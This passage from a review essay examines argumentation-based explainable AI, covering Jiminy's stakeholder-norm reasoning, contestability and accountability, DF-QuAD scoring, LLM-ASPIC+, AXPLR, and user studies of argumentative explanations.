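2. It puts all the stakeholders' arguments into one framework. This leaves a choice between protecting privacy and collecting data in order to report the danger.
3. It combines the norms themselves, so that one argument can use norms from several stakeholders. The manufacturer's norm that a company registered in Norway does business there now joins with the law's norm about such businesses. The new argument makes things worse, and there are three options instead of two.
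4. It applies priority rules of its own. Because the speaker collects data, the law outranks the manufacturer, and because there is a danger, the law outranks the user.

The speaker ends up obeying the law, following the data protection rules and reporting the danger. According to the explanation, the duty to report comes from a norm that the user supplied. An argument from the law defeats the user's privacy norm because Jiminy's own priority rule favours the law. This is an advance on the care robot, because a user who objects can see which rule to challenge and, for most of the rules, who put it there.

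The exception is the priority rule that settled the matter. In an extended abstract also called *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues claim that it is transparent which stakeholder supported which decision, but they take Jiminy's own norms as given. Some safeguards limit the damage. The stakeholders' norms are open to public scrutiny, a stakeholder can't use its own reading of the facts to promote itself, and for sensitive uses the stakeholders can agree to stop at the earliest level that resolves the dilemma.

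*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018), which describes the forerunner of this system, shows how much can depend on such a setting. Its example is a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana. One preferred extension calls for alerting the police and the other for leaving the matter to the parents. The paper ranks the values involved, with legality at the top and health at the bottom, and then compares the sets of values behind the two extensions.

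Under their democratic principle, one set of values is at least as good as another if, for each value in the other set, it contains one ranked at least as high. Legality outranks everything on the parents' side, so the house calls the police. Under their elitist principle, each value in a set needs only to rank at least as high as some value in the other set. Both sets include health, the lowest value, so they tie. The explanation that the house gives the family cites "the democratic principle" but leaves out who chose that principle and who put legality first.

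Liao and colleagues suggest that certification authorities might supply the ranking when they approve a product, and that users might set it for systems that can do little harm. They leave open how to settle the ranking and how to treat stakeholders fairly. A user who submits norms last, after seeing everyone else's, could have an unfair advantage. On explanation, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which describes Jiminy's strategy, says only that argumentation may make an agent's decisions simpler to explain.

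### Contesting a decision and hiding behind one

Knowing which rule to attack helps only if an attack can change something. In *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) argue that a contestable system needs explanations, a way for the challenger to give grounds, a way for the system to correct what a successful challenge exposes, and a way for the system and the challenger to interact. They believe argumentation is ideally suited to provide all four, because an objection is an argument that can enter the framework and change which arguments are accepted.

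In their example, a lender refuses loans to applicants who have not been continuously employed, and its rules count any career break as an interruption. An applicant can contest the refusal, the reasoning that led to it, or the model as a whole. Someone who took parental leave gains little from learning that "career breaks" counted against her. If she can see the rule, she can object that it penalises parents, and the lender can add an exception.

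The care robot fits this scheme quite well. The daughter could contest the warning, the autonomy score, or u7 itself, and the learning method offers a possible remedy. If ethicists judged that respecting a refusal mattered more than preventing a small harm in a new case, the program would have to raise a bound. But Liao and the Andersons describe no way for her to ask for that. Leofante and colleagues concede that their own claim still needs evidence from building contestable systems, and that combining the existing pieces will take considerable engineering.

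In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) worry that explanations can draw attention away from the people who should answer for a decision. People blame those who act for bad reasons, so a system that offers reasons may look like a proper target for blame. Explanations may also give the people affected by a decision a false sense of control, which makes them seem partly responsible for it. A company can exploit both impressions. For example, a rejected applicant who has been told how to qualify next time may seem to have only herself to blame, and people may overlook the company that chose the criteria.

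This argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Lima and colleagues cite studies in which people blame machines for harm whether or not the machines explain themselves, and others that link blame to perceived reasons and intentions. They infer that explanations would add to the blame, but they didn't run an experiment comparing the same system with and without explanations. They also limit the argument to post hoc explanations and recommend interpretable systems instead. The care robot seems closer to an interpretable system, since anyone with the scores and the ten clauses can redo its choice by hand.

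The worry still partly applies. A listener who hears "the robot warned her because preventing harm mattered more" will picture a robot weighing values, however the explanation came about. Lima and colleagues suggest that explanations should avoid stressing the machine's agency and might even disclaim it. For the care robot, that could mean telling the family that the developers' rule ranks preventing harm above autonomy, and explaining whose judgements the rule came from.

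In the article on machine ethics, first published in Chinese in 2024, Liao distinguishes two senses in which something can have intentions. The realist sense requires understanding and consciousness, while the instrumental sense requires only that it be useful to describe the thing as having intentions. Liao holds that machines have intentions only in the instrumental sense, and therefore calls their choices "weak agent decision-making" and denies them responsibility. On this view, their autonomy consists of computing rather than reflecting. Liao also wants machines to assign responsibility, which is risky because the developer who would often deserve the blame also controls the program that assigns it.

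Lima and colleagues want the law to set the duties of developers and users before a system goes into service, because companies left to regulate themselves could offer explanations instead of accepting liability. They adopt the political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability, in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can question it, judge it and impose consequences.

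Leofante and colleagues' proposal is compatible with this, and each needs the other, because a regulator with the power to punish has to find the faulty rule, and an applicant who has found it needs someone with a duty to change it. Jiminy's priority rules are the obvious place to start. If a named body had to approve the rule that puts the law above the user, a user overruled because of it would know where to complain.

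## Argument-based explanation compared with other methods

An explanation can lead a refused applicant to the rule that needs changing only if it cites what actually produced the decision. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2022), in *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers*, contrast such faithful explanations with plausible ones, which agree with human judgement. For example, a path through fifteen branches of a decision tree records exactly how the program decided but is too long for most people to take in. An explanation that sounds right but has little to do with the decision is more dangerous, because nobody has a reason to doubt it.

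### The main alternatives

Feature attribution scores each feature of the input for its influence on the prediction. LIME, one of the best-known methods, varies the input slightly, measures how the prediction changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), the weights of that sum serve as the explanation. SHAP divides the prediction among the features according to what each adds, on average, to combinations of the others. Both methods are post hoc. LIME's weights describe an approximation that may not match the model, and one score per feature doesn't show how features work together.

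A counterfactual explanation is a change to the input that would have changed the outcome, such as "with £3,000 more income, you would have got the loan". Anyone with access to the model can check this by running it on the changed input. But the applicant learns how to get a different answer rather than why they got this one, and there are usually many such changes to choose from.

A language model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call chain of thought. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* that these models generate text piece by piece, which does not guarantee that the steps follow from one another or that the answer follows from the steps. The reader may see a sound argument for an answer that the model reached in some other way.

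The survey *Argumentation and explainable artificial intelligence* (2021) presents argumentation as a way to show, step by step, how an AI system reaches a decision. Whether it does so depends on which of three roles it plays:

- The arguments make the decision.
- Researchers fit the arguments to a model that decides by other means.
- A language model imitates the steps of argumentation in the text it writes.

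### Arguments that make the decision

The care robot comes close to this role, since its arguments reproduce an existing decision rule. Fake-news detection is a harder case because nobody has written the arguments down beforehand.

Kotonya and Toni (2019), in *Gradual Argumentation Evaluation for Stance Aggregation in Automated Fake News Detection*, took the arguments from Twitter conversations. Tweets in a thread support or attack one another, and an algorithm called DF-QuAD calculates the original claim's strength, taking the replies into account. The system labels the claim true if its strength is above 0.5.

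In DF-QuAD, every argument starts with a base score between 0 and 1. The algorithm combines attackers of strength *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ into a single number, 1 − (1 − *v*₁)…(1 − *v*ₙ), and combines the supporters in the same way. Let *A* be the combined attack, *S* the combined support and *b* the base score. The final strength is then:

- *b* − *b*(*A* − *S*) if the attack is stronger
- *b* + (1 − *b*)(*S* − *A*) otherwise.

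Readers can inspect the calculation, but it can still give bad results. Ten attackers with a strength of only 0.2 each have a combined strength of 0.89, so ten accounts repeating one weak objection could get a true claim rejected. The explanation would still be faithful to the calculation, and a reader who saw ten copies of the same objection could spot the problem.

Liao's own detector also uses arguments with numerical strengths. In *A quantitative argumentation-based Automated eXplainable Decision System for fake news detection*, Chi and Liao (2022) describe an entirely data-driven system that runs more automatically and at a larger scale than others of its type. It explains its results to users through dialogue trees. Chi and Liao report competitive accuracy, and better transparency and interpretability than pure machine-learning methods. They add that checking the explanations can reveal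 problems in the algorithms. This is probably the strongest reason to use such a system, provided the arguments determine the verdict. Even then, the explanation covers only what happens after the learned parts have turned text into arguments and numbers, and a mistake in that step may be hard to trace.

Freedman and colleagues' argumentative language models show this division clearly. The language model writes arguments for and against a claim and rates the strength of each, and DF-QuAD then calculates the claim's final strength. One of their examples is the claim that it is a good idea to drink milk when you have a cough. The supporting argument is that milk is a traditional remedy, and the opposing argument is that no scientific studies have confirmed it. If the model rates these arguments at 0.85 and 0.70, and the claim starts at a neutral 0.5, the claim ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575,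 so the system classifies it as true. If a user lowers the supporting argument's rating to 0.60, the result falls to 0.45 and the system no longer classifies the claim as true.

The researchers tested this on true-or-false claims that they adapted from existing question sets. In one version every claim starts at 0.5, and in another the language model sets the starting score. With one argument on each side, the accuracies were:

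| Model and source of claims | Model's confidence alone | Chain of thought | Arguments, neutral start | Arguments, model's starting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, common misconceptions | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o mini, strategic reasoning | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o mini, medical exams | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, medical exams | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

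Freedman and colleagues conclude that their method performs about as well as chain of thought while giving faithful explanations. But it matches chain of thought only when the model sets the starting score, and then it is hardly more accurate than the model's confidence without any arguments. When the verdict depends on the arguments alone, accuracy is five to nine points lower than with that confidence. The arguments may still change individual verdicts in both directions, but much of the accuracy seems to come from the starting score, which no argument explains. A claim that starts at 0.9 stays above 0.5 unless the attack outweighs the support by about 0.44, so the accurate explanation for accepting it is often that the model already rated it as likely.

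Liao's objection that a language model's explanation is the same kind of output as its answer also applies to the model's ratings. DF-QuAD shows exactly what follows from a rating of 0.85, but nobody can say why the model gave 0.85 instead of 0.65.

LLM-ASPIC+ (2025), from Liao's group, divides the work differently between a language model and a solver. It uses ASPIC+, a formal system that builds arguments from premises and rules, some strict and some open to exceptions. An argument can attack another's premise, its conclusion or the step between them, and preferences determine which attacks succeed. The language model translates the text into this formal system and reasons with it, and an ASPIC+ solver then resolves the conflicts. LLM-ASPIC+ scored 87.1% and 82.6% on two sets from BoardgameQA, a collection of puzzles with contradictory information and preferences for settling the contradictions.

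This arrangement gives a faithful account of how a conflict ended, because the solver's record shows which argument defeated which. It also removes the need for ratings. But it can't show that the language model read the puzzle correctly, and if the model misreads a rule, the solver will apply the misread version.

The better reason to keep the solver is now that it leaves a record someone can check. Accuracy is no longer much of a reason to add it, since Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) found in *ArgGYM* that Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, scores 92.8% on the full BoardgameQA test set without one. This is only a rough comparison because the test sets are not identical.

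### Arguments fitted to another model

Argumentation can also explain a model that doesn't use it. Rago (2024), in *A Little of That Human Touch*, describes a general method of picking out parts of the model that could serve as arguments, deciding what should count as attack or support between them, and building the explanation from the result. Rago reports that such explanations had advantages over SHAP "in certain conditions". They are post hoc, so their faithfulness to the model is open to question, as it is with LIME and SHAP.

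Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's method, AXPLR, shows how difficult that question can be even for a very simple model. Their classifier looks for patterns in a review and adds up the weights of those it finds. For "There is nothing better than hot sausages of this restaurant", the weights are:

- 1.2 for a positive word ("better")
- 0.5 for "hot sausages"
- −0.4 for "nothing"
- −0.9 for "nothing" followed by a positive word
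- −0.1 as a constant.

The total is 0.3, so the classifier labels the review positive. An ordinary list of weights gives "better" as the main reason, but the "nothing" before it largely cancels that weight. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni argue that "hot sausages" actually decides the result.

AXPLR treats the patterns as arguments, so overlapping ones can attack or support each other. In one of its two versions, each specific pattern acts on general ones and divides its strength equally among them. "Nothing better" then lowers the score of "better" by 0.45, but "better" is still the main reason at 0.75. In the other version, general patterns act on specific ones. "Better" then counts in the score for "nothing better", which is 0.1 against, and "hot sausages" becomes the main reason at 0.5.

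Both versions total 0.3, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni prove that their arguments always produce the classifier's prediction. But the two versions give different main reasons for that prediction, so matching the output is a weaker test than faithfulness. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni acknowledge that the strengths they assign to the arguments don't exist in the classifier, and say they chose this approximation to make the explanations plausible.

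The problem is harder still with large language models. Rago knew of no way to represent the transformer, the architecture behind them, as a set of arguments, and suggested that putting an argumentative wrapper around the model might be simpler. Freedman and colleagues' system and LLM-ASPIC+ both take roughly this approach.

### Language models that imitate the steps

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), a team that included Liao, tried teaching the procedure to the language model itself. In *Enhancing Conflict Resolution in Language Models via Abstract Argumentation*, they generated 60,000 argumentation frameworks, each with 6 to 25 arguments, and used them to fine-tune Llama-3 and Qwen2.5. For the grounded extension, each example included a written explanation that built the extension step by step, labelling each argument as accepted, rejected or undecided.

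Before this training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 found the exact grounded extension in 18% of test cases and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in 31%. Afterwards they managed 95% and 97%. For frameworks of the sizes used in training, the written explanations made little difference. They mattered on larger ones, with 26 to 35 arguments:

| Text in the training examples | Qwen2.5 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
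| Answer only | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Answer and the result of each step | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Answer, results and the reason for each step | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The model writes the steps before the answer, and learning to write reasons helps it get the answer right, which suggests that the answer depends partly on the steps. This is encouraging for faithfulness, but it doesn't establish that a particular explanation is faithful. A more direct test would be to alter one step halfway through and check whether the answer changes to match.

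The model's text needs checking because it sometimes contains mistakes. In one case the model justified a step by citing an attack that was not in the framework. In others it misread a label it had assigned correctly, or stopped too early. A short program can catch all of these errors, but it can also compute the grounded extension itself without error. The fine-tuned model would be most useful if it could also turn a real dispute into a framework, which Li and colleagues leave to later work.

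Newer models do much better at formal argumentation, but their answers still need checking. Deveci and colleagues tested 18 models on 1,440 problems built on ASPIC+ and used a solver to mark the answers. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved 82.4%. The study did not include Anthropic's models or OpenAI's proprietary ones, so other current models may do better.

The task closest to explanation is defeat diagnosis, which means finding where the support for a rejected claim fails and which arguments are responsible. A refused applicant needs this kind of answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash got it completely right in 57.5% of cases, though its average score with partial credit was 93.6 out of 100. Its explanations were often almost right, which makes the errors easy to miss.

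Training on these problems improved Qwen3.5-4B unevenly. Its success rate rose from 24.4% to 80.0% on tasks such as adding an argument to change the outcome, but only from 16.4% to 26.6% on tasks that involved formalising and analysing existing arguments.

Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez (2026), in *DeFAb*, report that two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, scored perfectly on 336 tasks based on biological data. In each task, the model must supply a missing fact or rule, or add an exception that blocks a wrong prediction. Four other models failed 1,054 times in total. Only 36 of these failures were valid answers that missed the target, and the rest broke the required format or ran out of space.

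The perfect scores mean less than they seem to, because simple symbolic repairs also solve every task. Suppose a theory predicts that birds fly, and someone observes a penguin that doesn't. Adding an exception for that one penguin passes the test, but the theory still wrongly predicts that other penguins fly. The same shortcut would explain a decision poorly. An applicant told "We made an exception in your case" wouldn't learn the reason for the exception, even if the statement were consistent with every rule on file.

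### Whether the explanations help people

The most favourable evidence comes from Lee and Ram's *Explainable Deep Learning for False Information Identification* (2024). Their system compares a claim with the evidence by building a network of words from both and marking the links as positive or negative. It then calculates how consistent the signs are and passes the result to a machine-learning model. Lee and Ram report that the framework outperformed leading methods and improved people's performance on the task, their trust in the algorithm and their confidence in their decisions.

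The gain in performance matters most, because Ye and Johnson's older study of auditors measured only changes in belief. But Lee and Ram tested something different from Liao's proposal. They used a theory of argument to design an input, and a trained model still made the decision. Their result suggests that relating a claim to its evidence helps people, but it doesn't show that people benefit from seeing which arguments attack which others.

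Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni compared argument-based explanations with feature weights by asking online workers whether phrases from clothing reviews were signs of a positive or a negative opinion. AXPLR's scores had a correlation of about 0.69 with the workers' answers, compared with about 0.53 for the plain weights. The version of AXPLR that did best in this test was the one that still ranks "better" first in the sausage review.

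They then tested whether the explanations helped people recognise fake hotel reviews, which people otherwise do little better than chance. Participants studied ten reviews with explanations and then judged others, with and without further help. AXPLR was competitive with the plain weights and with highlighted words from another classifier, but not significantly better. The argument-based explanations matched human judgement more closely, but they did not clearly help people do the task. With about 25 people per method, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

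Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, phrased three kinds of explanation as arguments and asked eight physicians to rate them. The cases were ten patients who had briefly lost consciousness. The first kind cited the features that LIME scored as most important, the second gave counterfactuals, and the third ruled out the other diagnoses. The study doesn't compare argumentation with feature attribution, since LIME supplied the content of the first kind.

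The study also shows how easily an explanation can become more plausible but less faithful to the model. If LIME's top two features were not among those that medical experts considered relevant, the researchers replaced them with lower-ranked features that were. This probably made the arguments seem more sensible. But if the model had based a diagnosis on an irrelevant feature, the substitution would have hidden a fault that a physician needed to know about.

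Trust is a poor measure of an explanation's success because people may trust explanations they understand poorly. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) reports a study in which people saw six kinds of display explaining biased models. Participants understood the LIME display best, and those who understood more tended to trust less. The most trusted display, which shows how the prediction changes as one feature varies, was among the least understood.
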